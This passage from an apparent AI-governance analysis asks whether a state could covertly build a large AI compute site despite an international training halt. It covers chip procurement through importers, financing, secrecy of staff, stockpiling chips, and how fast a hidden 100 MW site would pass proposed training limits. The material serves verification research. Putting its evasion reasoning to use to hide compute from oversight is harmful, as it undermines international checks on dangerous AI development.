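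Trade records can identify a large importer without showing whom it works for. C4ADS (2026), an organisation that investigates illicit networks, traced the ownership of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. It found a web of owners who may have ties to China. The computing equipment for the converted mine would cost about $1.9 billion, so one importer like Megaspeed could supply all of it.

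Buying the chips in small lots would be slow. C4ADS also found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in total, or about $270,000 each. Equipping the mine would take nearly 7,000 shipments of that size. The $26 billion of computing equipment for a gigawatt campus would have to come from a manufacturer or a very large dealer.

A rich Gulf state could pay for the campus from its sovereign wealth fund, without involving lenders. A poorer haven would need foreign money, and banks would ask who the customers were.

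Experience in the United States suggests that many staff and local officials can keep quiet about a project's details. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reports that technology companies use secrecy agreements with local governments, and that residents in dozens of places complained of secretive data centre projects. But such agreements don't stop residents from noticing a huge building site.

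Wasil and colleagues count employees, contractors and local residents among the possible whistleblowers. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a gigawatt campus would have more than 200 interruptions a day, so it would need a large permanent staff who knew what they were maintaining. It seems unlikely that all of them would stay silent for years, especially if foreign governments offered rewards. The converted mine would need far fewer specialists, and an authoritarian government might be able to choose specialists whose families lived in the country.

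### The case that a haven could succeed

State ownership could help a haven build a campus quickly or unnoticed, because it speeds up approvals and keeps the paperwork private. But the government can't control the satellites overhead or the companies that make the chips. Closing a large area of land and refusing all questions would also give analysts a reason to look.

A patient state could also buy turbines and transformers years early, in the utility's name, and stockpile chips before anyone restricted them. This would largely work for power equipment, because such orders look ordinary. Stored chips, however, quickly become outdated. Computing capacity per watt at the largest sites rises by about 40% a year, so chips stored for two years would deliver roughly half as much computing per watt as new ones. MIRI expects states that agreed to a halt to locate a very large share of existing chips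 at the start, which would leave few to hoard. But a haven outside the agreement could have bought its chips before the search began.

Existing power supplies are an advantage for a mid-sized site. For a gigawatt site, the government would have to close something as large as a smelter to free up enough power, and the site would still need its cooling plant outdoors.

The hardest argument to answer is that the computing needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to lower the amount of computing that a dangerous model requires, so any fixed limit has to come down over time. The converted mine already shows the problem. If its chips achieve 30% of their peak speed (an assumption), it performs:

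83,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 = 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

At that rate, the mine could match GPT-5's estimated training computation in about 15 days. Four proposed international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The mine would pass the lowest limit in less than six hours and the highest in about eight months.

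The leading developers improve too, and a gigawatt campus does 14 times as much computing as the mine, so a haven that relied on the mine would probably stay well behind them rather than take the lead in AI. But if some fixed level of capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, a hidden 100 MW site would only need more time to reach it.
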